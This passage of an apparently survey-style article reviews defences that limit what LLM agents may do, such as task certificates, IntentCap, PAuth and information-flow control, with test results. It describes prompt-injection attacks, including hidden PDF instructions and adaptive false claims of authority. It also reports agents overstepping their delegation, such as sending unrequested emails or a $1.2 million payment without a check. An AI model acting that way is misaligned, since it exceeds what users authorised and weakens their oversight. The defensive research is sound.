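| Binding | Prevents someone else from using it | This salesperson, this application and this session |
| Classes of action | Lists what the request allows and rules out | Allowed: read, create. Denied: update, delete, export |
| Resource limits | Lists the data the agent may touch | This customer's contact record |
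| Effect limits | Caps what a call may change | One saved draft, nothing sent |
| Confidence | Records how sure the interpretation is | High |
| Review mode | Sets how far a call may go without review | Save as a draft |
| Expiry | Ends the authority | After five minutes, or once the draft exists |

The certificate limits the agent at two points. Before the agent plans anything, the server removes the tools that the request doesn't call for. This still leaves the agent free to misuse the remaining tools, so the server also checks the content of each call, or its payload. It accepts a call to tool $t$ with payload $x$ only if

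$$\text{class}(t) \subseteq I^{+}, \quad \text{class}(t) \cap I^{-} = \varnothing, \quad B_R(x) = 1, \quad B_E(\hat{e}) = 1$$

Here $I^{+}$ and $I^{-}$ are the allowed and denied classes of action. $B_R$ checks the resource limits, and $B_E$ checks whether $\hat{e}$, the server's estimate of what the call would do, is within the effect limits.

In one example, a user asks for a new entry with an amount of 23.50. The agent needs the tool that creates entries, so filtering can't remove it. But if the agent tries to enter 2350, the payload check blocks the call.

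Zhu and Wang tested the two measures on 54 simulated attacks with each of three models. With all tools visible, the models proposed an unsafe call in 50 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Filtering the tools lowered this to between 44 and 70 per cent. When the payload check was added, the server accepted none of the unsafe calls, so most of the protection in this test came from that check.

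If a call passes but the interpretation is uncertain or the action is risky, the server can save the call as a draft or ask the user to confirm it instead of running it immediately. For a request with several stages, Zhu and Wang recommend a separate certificate for each stage. If a user wants to find duplicate records and delete one, the first certificate allows only the search. The server issues the second after the user has chosen the record.

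### Two different guarantees

The certificate system provides two guarantees, both of which assume that every call passes through the server. The first is that a task can narrow the static permissions but never widen them. This holds even if an attacker controls the model that writes the certificate, because the server also checks every call against the static permissions.

The second guarantee is that the agent doesn't exceed the request. Let $G(u)$ be the set of calls that the request $u$ authorises, as specified independently of the model that wrote the certificate. Then

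$$\text{executed}(u, t, x) \;\Rightarrow\; (t, x) \in G(u)$$

but only under two further conditions. The certificate must be no broader than $G(u)$ in any field, and the real effect of each call must stay within the server's estimate.

The first condition fails if the certificate for the follow-up email covers "information about the customer" instead of "this customer's contact record". A search of the manager's mailbox for the customer's name would then pass the check. The second fails if a tool meant to save a draft also sends a copy to the whole team. In both cases, the assistant would still be within its static permissions.

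Zhu and Wang then let three openly available models write the certificates and plan the calls. Of 306 trials, 198 involved an attack or an ambiguous request. In those 198, the server accepted 40 calls that went beyond the request, all as drafts, and executed none of them. In 24 of the 40, the certificate had no adequate limit on the amount or the resource. In the other 16, a misleading tool description disguised a deletion as the creation of a record.

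The lack of unsafe executions can't be credited to the certificates alone, because Zhu and Wang built them on top of an existing gateway that already turns risky changes into drafts. In a separate test with scripted calls, that gateway executed nothing unsafe even without certificates. Zhu and Wang didn't repeat the three-model trials without certificates, so the certificates' contribution is unknown.

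The other 108 trials were ordinary tasks, and none was completed without review. In 36 the result was a draft, and in 67 the agent made an invalid call. Ending with a draft is less of a problem for the follow-up email, because the salesperson asked for a saved draft.

However, drafts protect only against unwanted changes. When the assistant reads the manager's mail, the harm is done as soon as the message comes back, and a later reviewer can't undo it. Only the payload check protects against this kind of overreach, and it depends on accurate resource limits.

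When models wrote those limits for 55 test requests, they identified the right class of action in 73 to 85 per cent of cases, but the right resource limits in only 18 to 58 per cent. A model may therefore correctly identify that the salesperson wants a draft, but set the wrong limits on which records the assistant may use.

Stricter rules for the limits might help. When Zhu and Wang applied such rules to the recorded trials, unsafe drafts fell from 40 to 0, but useful drafts also fell, from 36 to 15. They wrote the rules after examining the failures, so the improvement could be smaller on new tasks.

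### Deciding who may fill in each field

Conseca and intent certificates prevent planted text from affecting how the request is interpreted, but it can still influence the values in a tool call. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* presents IntentCap, a system that lets only one kind of source fill each field of a permission.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs, save them as spreadsheets and open one issue (a kind of task report) in a named repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. One of the PDFs contains hidden instructions to use a different repository. A rule that lets the agent open issues anywhere on GitHub wouldn't stop this. The agent could also choose the wrong repository without an attacker if it mistook a table heading for the repository's name.

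IntentCap distinguishes four kinds of source:

| Source | What it may supply | For the follow-up email |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Goal, selected items, destinations and approvals | Which customer to write to |
| Workflow instructions | Steps of a procedure | The company's usual steps for a follow-up |
| Tool descriptions | Available functions and their parameters | The parts a draft must have |
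| Files and tool results | Observed values | The customer's order number |

A language model proposes a permission for one operation, and a program accepts or rejects it. For the repository, the proposal has to point to where the name appears in the user's request. The attacker's repository doesn't appear there, so the program refuses the call. The text of the issue can come from the PDFs, because that text is data and gives the agent no authority. Deciding whether it should leave the company is a separate problem, which requires tracking information after the agent has read it.

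This approach would stop the mailbox search if the company requires the choice of mailbox to come from the user. But the customer's email address could be a problem, because a salesperson usually gives the customer's name and the address comes from the contact record, which isn't part of the request. IntentCap allows a value to combine several sources only if the value is data or the user has authorised a way of selecting it. The salesperson might therefore have to pick the contact record from a list.

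The researchers replayed 3,746 security-related events from four existing benchmarks, and IntentCap wrongly accepted none of them. In a test of usefulness, it also covered all 3,813 legitimate actions. When the researchers merged the four sources into a single trusted one, IntentCap wrongly accepted 3,593 of 3,823 events, or 94 per cent. Merging only two sources still led it to accept 43 to 50 per cent, depending on the pair.

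These results show that the program needs the labels, but not how reliable the labels are. An attacker who knows how IntentCap works could target the earlier steps, in which the system labels each source and proposes a permission. The researchers left testing such adaptive attacks to future work. They also haven't measured how often attacks succeed from start to finish, so how IntentCap would perform with a working agent is not yet known.

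### Letting each service work out what to expect

*Beyond OAuth* proposes a system called PAuth, in which each service interprets the request for itself. Suppose a user writes: if my Citi credit card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account. The user signs the request so that the agent can't change it, and both banks receive a copy. A language model at each bank translates it into a short program, from which a fixed procedure extracts the call that the bank should expect. Chase arrives at

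$$b > 1000 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{transfer}\left(\text{amount} = \tfrac{b}{4},\ \text{recipient} = \text{the user's Citi account}\right)$$

where $b$ is the balance. When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns $1,200 with a signature that shows where the figure came from. Chase checks the signature and calculates that the payment should be $300. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user to approve the payment.

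A fixed scope couldn't express this limit, because the right amount depends on a figure that is unknown when the task begins. In tests, PAuth accepted all the calls in 100 ordinary tasks without asking the user. It also caught all 634 calls that the researchers had altered, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition.

However, PAuth assumes that the request is unambiguous and that the services' models translate it correctly. The paper treats ambiguity as a separate problem, which the agent could reduce by restating the task for the user to confirm. If a model repeatedly fails to produce a translation that follows the rules of PAuth's restricted language, the service asks the user before authorising any call, so the failure doesn't give the agent extra access. But a translation that follows the rules could still misstate what the user meant.

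"Draft a follow-up email" is a much harder request for PAuth than a bank payment, because a service can calculate a quarter of a balance but can't predict the wording of an email. PAuth marks any value that a language model has to produce as unpredictable, and no actual value can match it. The mail service would therefore probably ask the salesperson to approve the draft.

Sharing the request with every connected service also discloses the information in it. If the salesperson mentions that the customer is threatening to sue, the calendar provider would learn this too, even though the task doesn't involve the calendar.

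### Limits that start from the agent's plan

In Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, the starting point is the agent's plan rather than the user's request. MiniScope looks up which OAuth scopes would permit each planned call and finds the cheapest set that covers the whole plan:

$$\min \sum_{v} \text{cost}(v)\, x_v \quad \text{such that the chosen scopes permit every planned call}$$

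Here $x_v$ is 1 if the set includes scope $v$ and 0 otherwise. MiniScope weights each scope by the number of different operations it permits, so it avoids broad scopes where narrower ones would do. The user then decides whether to grant any new scopes.

This calculation is useful because scopes overlap in confusing ways. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the 37 operations can each be authorised by more than one scope. When the researchers asked language models to choose the smallest set instead, proprietary models found it in 70 to 83 per cent of cases and open ones in 20 to 34 per cent.

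The lowest-cost set of scopes isn't necessarily the only reasonable one. Two scopes might permit the same call while each also permits something the other doesn't, so neither is narrower. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope chooses between them by cost and doesn't discuss whether the best answer is unique. Counting operations can also be misleading, since permission to delete one mailbox may matter more than permission to read ten calendars.

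The bigger problem for the office assistant is that MiniScope minimises permissions for whatever the assistant plans to do. If the assistant plans to search the manager's mailbox, MiniScope finds the narrowest scope that allows the search. The user can refuse to grant that scope, but once the assistant has a scope for reading mail, MiniScope doesn't check which messages the assistant reads.

Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, also start from what the agent proposes, but they limit its tools one step at a time. The system divides tools into low-risk and high-risk ones. If $S_k$ is the set of tools the agent proposes at step $k$, and $T_L$ and $T_H$ are the low-risk and high-risk tools, the agent gets

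$$T_k = \begin{cases} S_k & \text{if } S_k \subseteq T_H \\ T_L & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If an agent proposes only high-risk tools, it gets only those tools. Otherwise, it gets all the low-risk tools, and any high-risk call must wait for a later step. A language model then judges each high-risk call from a short summary of the user's request and the progress so far.

AgenTRIM was tested on AgentDojo, a common prompt injection benchmark, with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 versions containing an attack. It had a lower attack success rate than the benchmark's own defences it was compared with, and completed more tasks than an unprotected agent. It took about 1.85 times as long and cost about twice as much.

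By default, however, AgenTRIM treats read-only tools as low-risk, so the office assistant could search the manager's mailbox without the judge checking the call. A company could label the search tool as high-risk, but a language model would then make the decision. That model's summary also draws on the results of earlier calls, so planted text might still influence it.

### Exact enforcement of a wrong interpretation

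The systems would probably treat the mailbox search differently:

| System | What it interprets | Likely result for the mailbox search |
|---|---|---|
| Conseca | The request and trusted context | Refused if the policy doesn't allow it |
| Intent certificates | The request | Refused if the resource limits are narrow enough |
| IntentCap | The request, separately from other sources | Refused unless the salesperson chose the mailbox |
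| PAuth | The request, separately at each service | Referred to the salesperson |
| MiniScope | The agent's plan | Allowed if the salesperson has granted a scope that covers it |
| AgenTRIM | The agent's proposed calls and progress | Allowed by default |

Once they have a limit, the first four can enforce it exactly. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) supports this part of the approach with tests of credentials restricted to particular actions and resources. One version, which also tied each credential to a secret key, handled all eight test cases correctly, including a stolen credential and an attempt to exceed the task. But the researchers supplied the limits themselves and did not try to derive them from a user's request.

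That derivation is the weak point of all four systems. Suppose one model interprets the salesperson's request as allowing access to the contact record, and another interprets it as allowing access to anything about the customer. The software would enforce either limit as given. Under the broader limit, the mailbox search would pass every check, and the record of the task would show no violation.

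Most of the tests give little evidence of how often this would happen. PAuth's results are for unambiguous requests, and IntentCap takes files, destinations and approvals from structured choices by the user. Zhu and Wang measured interpretation, and their models got the resource limits wrong in at least 42 per cent of requests, but they wrote both the requests and the correct answers themselves.

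It is also easier to notice that a certificate is too narrow than that it is too broad. The salesperson will complain if the assistant can't finish the email, but an overly broad certificate may just result in a better email. A company that adjusts its certificates in response to complaints would therefore tend to make them broader over time.

Conseca can show its policy to the user before the task begins, though this helps only if the user reads it carefully. A company could also test the interpretation directly by having someone who didn't design the system write down what a sample of real requests authorises, then comparing the certificates with those answers. This would be a practical way to check the first condition of Zhu and Wang's second guarantee.

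## Can limits follow information the agent has already read?

Most task certificates check one tool call at a time, but several permitted calls can together disclose forbidden information. Suppose the salesperson asks the office assistant to send the follow-up email as well as write it. The assistant is allowed to read the customer's contact record and an internal pricing note, which gives the lowest price the company would accept, and to send one email to the customer. Each call passes its check even if the email tells the customer the lowest price, which she was not meant to know.

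Removing one of the permissions would prevent this, but the assistant needs the note to avoid offering a discount the company can't afford. Information-flow control leaves the permissions in place, but labels data and restricts where labelled data, and anything derived from it, may go.

### How labels combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this method to agents. One kind of label lists the people who may read a piece of data. If the agent derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, only people on both lists may read the result:

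$$\text{readers}(z) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

An email containing $z$ may go to a set of recipients $R$ only if $R \subseteq \text{readers}(z)$. For the follow-up email, the labels combine as follows:

| Step | Who may read the new data | Who may read anything derived from all the data so far |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the request | Anyone | Anyone |
| Read the contact record | Sales staff, customer | Sales staff, customer |
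| Read the pricing note | Sales staff | Sales staff |
| Send the email to the customer | – | Refused, because the customer is not on the list |

Another label records whether data is trusted, and anything derived even partly from untrusted data is also untrusted. The customer's last message would be untrusted because an outsider wrote it. The system can then refuse any consequential call, such as a payment, that the agent decides on after reading the message. This stops planted instructions from triggering those calls, even if the system doesn't recognise the instructions.

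Precise labelling is difficult with language models because any text in a model's context, meaning all the input it receives, could have influenced its answer. Costa and colleagues therefore give the answer the combined label of the whole context. As a result, the system would refuse to send the email to the customer even if the draft didn't mention prices.

### Noninterference

The strictest standard for such a system is noninterference, which means that changing the secret inputs leaves the permitted outputs unchanged. Tschantz and colleagues define it for a deterministic system $s$ that receives a sequence of observations $o$:

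$$o_1 \equiv o_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{exe}(s, o_1) \equiv \text{exe}(s, o_2)$$

Here $o_1 \equiv o_2$ means the two sequences differ only in secret information, and $\text{exe}(s, o)$ is the record of what the system observes and does. The two records may differ in the secrets observed, but the actions must be identical. If someone changed the lowest price in the pricing note, the customer would still have to receive the same email.

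Costa and colleagues settle for explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. It rules out direct flows of secret data but not leaks through the agent's choice of actions. Suppose the assistant sends a standard meeting invitation only if a private note says the company may lose the account. The invitation contains nothing from the note, but a customer who knows about this practice learns what the note says. Noninterference would forbid this, but it would also forbid essentially any call with publicly visible effects once the agent might have read a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

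### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, reduce this problem by hiding some data from the model that plans the task. The planner receives only the name of a variable, such as "reply_1", instead of the customer's message. It can pass the variable to a tool, or send it to a separate language model that has no tools and summarises its contents.

In CaMeL, the planner writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and checks each tool call according to where its data came from. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) explains that the plan can't depend on what the tools return. Text in the customer's message therefore can't add a step, even when it is a genuine complaint. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some features of Python make the plans hard to analyse in advance, which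 prevents strong guarantees about information flow.

FIDES, a more flexible system by Costa and colleagues, hides a tool result only if showing it would tighten the label on the planner's context. The planner can still open the variable holding the result, but the tighter label then limits its later calls. The planner can also have the separate model answer a restricted question, such as whether a message contains a complaint. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit of information, so a company may decide to let it influence an action even though it comes from an untrusted message. An attacker could make the answer wrong, but couldn't use it to deliver new instructions.

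Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark, with OpenAI's GPT-4o. These are the shares of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
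| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding data recovered some of the lost ability, but FIDES still completed only about 50 per cent of tasks on average across the four areas, compared with 84 per cent for the unprotected agent. It stopped every attack, while 152 succeeded against the unprotected agent. Many of the task failures were intended. For example, some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. A stronger model, o1, used the variables better and narrowed the gap in task completion.

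In this test, Costa and colleagues labeled a type of data untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, which a company couldn't know in advance. They also hid data only when it was untrusted, not when it was confidential. The results are therefore good evidence about prompt injection, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent would reveal the pricing note when there is no attacker.

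### Counting the approvals

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons overstate how much labels reduce an agent's usefulness. An unprotected agent in real use often has to ask a person to approve consequential calls, while an agent with labels needs approval only for calls that fail the policy. They therefore measure what share of tasks an agent can complete without approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that has to ask before each consequential call completed 24.3 per cent of tasks this way, and FIDES completed 50.1 per cent.

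Their own system, PRUDENTIA, raised the figure to 59.1 per cent by giving the planner information about the labels and policies so that it could plan around them. It can also prompt the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten calls.

However, the rule for outgoing messages in these tests can allow overreach. A message passes if its recipients may read the content *or* if the agent decided to send it in a trusted context. Costa and colleagues explain that a release in a trusted context "can be assumed to be intentional", which is reasonable if the only concern is an attacker. But the pricing note is the company's own document, so the assistant could read it, quote it to the customer and pass the check without an attacker being involved. To prevent this, the company would have to require that the recipients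 may read the content in every case.

### Who writes the labels?

As with a task certificate, exact enforcement doesn't help if the label is wrong. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients. This works well for the manager's mailbox, because the salesperson neither sent nor received the private messages between managers. But by default FIDES checks only tool calls and doesn't restrict what the agent tells its user. The company would also need to check the assistant's answers, or withhold the messages from the assistant.

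*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts a fixed gate in front of an organisation's documents. The gate releases a document only if its label and the requester's role and assignments allow it, however the request is worded. On 2,520 combinations of requester and document from an artificial clinic, the gate reproduced its policy exactly, as its design should ensure.

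In the more informative test, language models wrote the labels. They chose the right level of sensitivity for 78 to 86 per cent of documents, but one configuration identified the right list of permitted roles for only 23 per cent. When the models labelled the same documents five times with an identical request, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed, depending on the configuration. A document's content can show that it is sensitive, but often doesn't show who should receive it. Thornton and colleagues therefore want accountable people to write the policy.

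### Releasing only what the task needs

A list of permitted readers doesn't depend on the task. The customer may read her own order history, but a short reminder doesn't need to repeat it. Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, add a step that withholds data the task does not need. If $t$ is the user's task, $U$ the user's data and $q$ a question from an outsider, then

$$U_{\min} = M(t, U), \qquad \text{answer} = A(q, t, U_{\min})$$

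Here $M$ is a language model that selects the data and $A$ is the agent that talks to the outsider. Since $M$ never receives the question, the outsider can't influence the selection. If the outsider has a good reason to ask for more, the agent can refer the request to the user.

To test this, Bagdasarian and colleagues had outsiders invent circumstances that seemed to justify disclosure. In one case, an agent booking a restaurant was told that aliens would attack the Earth unless it revealed the user's age. The results with Google's Gemini Ultra were:

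| Design | Appropriate data shared | Private data protected | Private data protected under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the data | 98.9% | 94.4% | 45.2% |
| AirGapAgent | 88.7% | 97.2% | 96.7% |

The protection depends on a clear task description. When the researchers gave only a general area, such as "recommend" instead of a request for film ideas, average protection without an attack fell from 96.8 to 68.6 per cent. Even a more specific task, such as "draft a follow-up email", leaves open whether the email should mention past complaints. Gemini Ultra produced the reference answers, which favours agents based on the same model. It rated holiday preferences as appropriate for arranging a job interview, on the grounds that an employer might need to schedule shifts.

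Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants*, studied an assistant that fills in online forms, and asked people which fields it should complete. They measure usefulness and leakage separately:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{fields correctly filled}}{\text{fields that should be filled}}, \qquad \text{leakage} = \frac{\text{fields wrongly filled}}{\text{fields that should stay empty}}$$

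The researchers compared an assistant that censors itself with three designs in which a supervising model first decides which fields to fill. The best results came from a supervisor that writes an information flow card before deciding. The card states the five parameters of contextual integrity, along with the context and purpose of the flow.

This is easier with a form, where each field draws on one item of data, than with an email, where a single sentence can combine several. The office assistant might write, "Given your recent difficulties, we can extend the payment date," which reveals something about the customer's finances without copying any one record.

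*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) addresses this partly with a firewall that makes data less detailed before the agent receives it. For example, a home address becomes "the Paris area", and a list of medicines becomes a food allergy if that is all a booking requires. A second firewall converts each message from outside into a fixed set of fields, such as a price or a date. Ordinary software checks the fields and replaces free text, such as a hotel's name, with a neutral identifier, which leaves no field for a false claim of urgency.

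The rules for both firewalls are specific to an area of work, and a language model derives them from earlier conversations. In tests with 864 attacks across travel, property and insurance, the firewalls reduced the success rate of privacy attacks on GPT-5 from 84 to 10 per cent, and of attacks on its behaviour from 60 to 3 per cent. A fixed set of fields suits a hotel booking better than customer correspondence. If no field exists for a customer's unusual complaint, the firewall would remove the part of the message that the office assistant most needs.

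A system can also check the finished message. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, which has a language model identify each flow of information and judge whether to allow it. In live workflows with three tools, it lowered the leak rate of OpenAI's o3 from 28.6 to 16.7 per cent. The check needs no labels or fixed fields, but leaks remain, so some designers prefer to withhold data earlier.

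### Where information goes and what it is used for

Controlling who receives information doesn't control how it is used. Suppose the company has promised not to use payment history for marketing. The assistant opens the customer's record to find her address, sees that she always pays on time, and so adds an offer for a more expensive plan to its email. The customer is allowed to see her own payment history, so the email passes the check on who can read it, but the company has still broken its promise.

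Tschantz and colleagues addressed this in 2013 by asking how the actor would have planned without the information. In their example, an advertising network has promised not to use a visitor's gender for marketing. It can look up the visitor's record and has three advertisements:

| Advertisement | Value if the visitor is a woman | Value if the visitor is a man | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6 |
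| B | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 6 |

If the database always records gender, looking it up and then showing the better of A and C is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, where 0.9 is the discount for the delay. Showing B immediately is worth only 7. But if the network has to plan as though it can't learn the visitor's gender, B is best for everyone. Choosing A for women and C for men therefore uses gender for marketing.

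The formal account extends the Markov decision process to an actor that can't see the whole state of the world and learns about it through observations. Tschantz and colleagues group observations that differ only in the prohibited information. After each observation, the actor updates its beliefs as though it knew only which group the observation belonged to. The permitted plans are the ones that are best given those beliefs.

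This gives two definitions of compliance. The cognitive definition requires the actor to choose its plan as if it did not have the information, which Tschantz and colleagues prove implies noninterference. The behaviourist definition requires only that the actor's actions match some plan that would be best without the information. This is easier to observe but allows some use of the information. For example, if B came in two equally good versions, the network could show one to women and the other to men, which would use gender but not to improve its marketing.

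To check whether an agent used a customer's payment history, a company can run the agent again with the history changed. It can't do this with an employee, who would remember the original. If the agent's offers differ, it may have used the history. But language models often give different answers to the same input, so the company would have to compare many runs of each version. Even then, it would learn only about the records it tested.

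Deciding what the assistant should be ignorant of is harder. The record might also say "priority customer", a status the company gives to people who pay on time. Changing only the payment history would leave this clue in place, but removing everything related to payment could make the record useless. Missing data can also be a clue. Tschantz and colleagues point out that an auditor must decide whether the network has to ignore only the gender recorded in the database or also whether a gender is recorded at all.

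Like the planning account of actions, this one assumes known rewards and optimal planning. Keeping information from the agent is simpler than having the agent act as if it had never read it. The company could have one run of the assistant use the payment history to answer a question about an invoice, and a separate run choose offers without access to that history. This works as long as nothing from the first run reaches the second.

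### Summaries, memory and inference

Keeping runs separate becomes harder if the assistant has a memory. Suppose it summarises its week's work and saves one file for later use. The contact record of customer $a$ is open to the sales staff $s$ and to $a$, and that of customer $b$ to $s$ and $b$. For a summary of both, the permitted readers are

$$\{s, a\} \cap \{s, b\} = \{s\}$$

Neither customer may now receive anything derived from the summary, even though each was allowed to see their own record. If the assistant reads the file at the start of every task, it can no longer write to any customer.

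Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, call this label creep. They simulated systems with different sizes, agents and connections between agents. Some designs reduced the loss of usefulness, but none could prevent it completely. For example, the office assistant could keep a separate memory for each customer, but that wouldn't help with a report that compares customers.

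Labels can also be too loose. They restrict what an agent derives from restricted data, but not what it infers from data that anyone may read. If all staff can see the manager's calendar and expense claims, the assistant might infer from regular absences and hospital parking fees that the manager is ill. The combined label would still allow all staff to read this conclusion.

Withholding data doesn't always prevent inference either. In the attacks on *AirGapAgent*, the system withheld the user's gender in 73 per cent of the cases where it should have been private, but the agent refused to answer the question about gender in only 39 per cent. Bagdasarian and colleagues note that a model can guess gender from other details, such as an email address. Some of the answers may have been wrong, but a wrong guess about someone's health or finances can also do harm.

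### Controlled release

One remedy for label creep is to give results more precise labels. Costa and colleagues describe a method that finds which parts of the context influenced an answer, then regenerates the answer from those parts alone. If the follow-up email is just as good without the pricing note, the note's label can be dropped from the email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests measuring how much information an output carries about each source, instead of treating any influence as total.

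If the email does need something from a restricted source, someone has to authorise an exception, which researchers call declassification. The manager could approve the release of a promised discount, for example, but not of the lowest price. *Agent libOS* supports one-time releases tied to a particular agent, recipient, message and set of source versions. If the assistant changed the wording after the manager approved it, it would need a new approval. The system can't control what the customer does with the email.

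Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of PRUDENTIA because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. They prefer to have the user approve individual calls. The user can then judge each call in context, but frequent requests can lead people to approve without reading. The salesperson may also be the wrong person to ask, since the manager wrote the note.

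## Can an agent judge from context what it has been authorised to do?

Task certificates and labels both require someone to decide in advance what a task covers. People can often judge the limits of their authority without this. A new secretary told to "keep an eye on my inbox" won't accept a contract on the employer's behalf, even though nobody has ruled it out. If an agent could do the same, a company could leave more of these limits unwritten. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, who extended contextual integrity from information flows to actions, tested how well current models judge such limits.

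### Whose permission counts

A language model wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair are identical except for one clause. In one version, the sender claims that the recipient's assistant already has authority to reply, for instance under a company policy. In the other, the sender only says that an automatic reply would be fine.

An agent then reads one of the emails for its user, who has asked either for a summary or for a reply. Whether the agent should send anything therefore depends on the user's request, whatever the email claims. These are the shares of cases in which it sent a message:

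| User asked for | Email | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| A summary | Claims authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| A reply | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| A reply | Claims authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

The rates in the first two rows should be zero. The false claim raised Llama's rate by only four percentage points. The bigger problem is that Llama sent a message in half the cases where the user wanted a summary and nobody had claimed authority. An office assistant that behaved like this would often send the follow-up email when the salesperson had asked only for a draft.

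SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training against prompt injection, did worse. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest it may have learned to resist a particular style of injected command, which these emails don't contain. On 4,300 injections written by people, neither model sent anything. But when the user also wanted warnings about suspicious emails, Llama flagged 89.8 per cent of the injections and SecAlign 54.6 per cent.

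The agent's standing instructions probably raised the sending rates. They told it to send directly whenever appropriate, without drafting or asking first, and listed ordinary norms of communication as one reason to send. An agent with these instructions has some justification for answering an email that invites an automatic reply.

### Learning the limits from earlier requests

Users rarely say what they are not delegating. In a second experiment with 300 scenarios, a user lets an agent handle a certain kind of request from a colleague without listing any exclusions. The colleague then asks for something outside that scope. In 129 of the scenarios, the request would have the agent destroy something, impersonate someone or take data out of the organisation.

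In half of the comparison, the agent had first dealt with between one and ten legitimate requests from the same colleague. This reduced how often it carried out the out-of-scope request:

| Model | No earlier requests | Earlier legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The agents still carried out at least 93 per cent of legitimate requests, so they hadn't simply become more cautious. The earlier requests were only examples of what the delegation covered, with no refusals or warnings, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 inferred most of the limit from them. The other two models improved much less, by between a quarter and a third.

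An agent can also learn the wrong limit from its history. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had a user tell an agent to stop asking for confirmation during a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agent wrote a note for future sessions, which the researchers then gave it before a simulated high-stakes task in which it should check before acting.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the check in less than 1 per cent of cases without a note. With a note, Sonnet skipped it in 66 to 81 per cent of cases and Opus in 35 to 58 per cent, depending on the type of task. In one case, with no attacker involved, an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account because a user had once waived confirmation for a clean-up.

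Liang and colleagues describe the error in terms of scope. Let $\text{sc}(H)$ be the situations in which the permission in the history $H$ applies, and $\text{sc}(m)$ the situations that the note $m$ covers. The note is too broad if

$$\text{sc}(m) \setminus \text{sc}(H) \neq \varnothing$$

which means that it covers at least one situation the user's permission didn't. By their rating, this was true of 93 per cent of 599 notes. More careful notes wouldn't be a complete remedy, though. When the agents received the full transcript instead, with the user's exact words, they still acted unsafely in 10 to 60 per cent of cases.

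The two results are compatible. In the first experiment, the history showed a series of tasks within the scope, while in the second it contained a waiver, which is easy to extend to tasks the user never had in mind. An attacker could exploit this by first making harmless requests that shape what the agent treats as normal. A task certificate is safer in this respect because it expires with the task, so the next task starts without the waiver.

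### Two requests in one message

An agent can also wrongly treat permission for one action as permission for another requested in the same message. Suppose a colleague forwards a customer's complaint to the office assistant and asks it to log the complaint and confirm a refund to the customer. The salesperson has authorised the assistant to update internal records for this colleague, but not to write to customers.

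Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 100 scenarios with this structure. The agent had to work out from the email addresses who was outside the organisation. Agents nearly always did the internal job, but GPT-5.2 also wrote to the outsider in 65 per cent of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. When the user added that external messages needed sign-off, the rate fell to 12 per cent for GPT-5.2 and to zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

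The original delegation had already stated which actions the agent could take. Some agents evidently didn't read this as an only-for rule, but an explicit not-for rule worked well. A company that relies on an agent's judgement would therefore do well to state the exclusions it cares about most. It doesn't need the agent's judgement for this particular exclusion, because a mail server can check whether an address belongs to the company.

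### When true and false approvals look the same

The emails in the first experiment were fixed, but a real attacker can try again. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took 150 of the scenarios in which the user hadn't authorised any sending and let an automated attacker adapt its false claims to the agent's responses. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the success rate rose from 0.67 per cent with the fixed emails to 96.7 per cent with the adapted ones, so testing with only the fixed emails would have greatly understated its vulnerability. The same adapted emails also worked on Gemini 3 Pro (92.6 per cent), GPT-5.2 (89.3 per cent) and GPT-5.4 (63.3 per cent).

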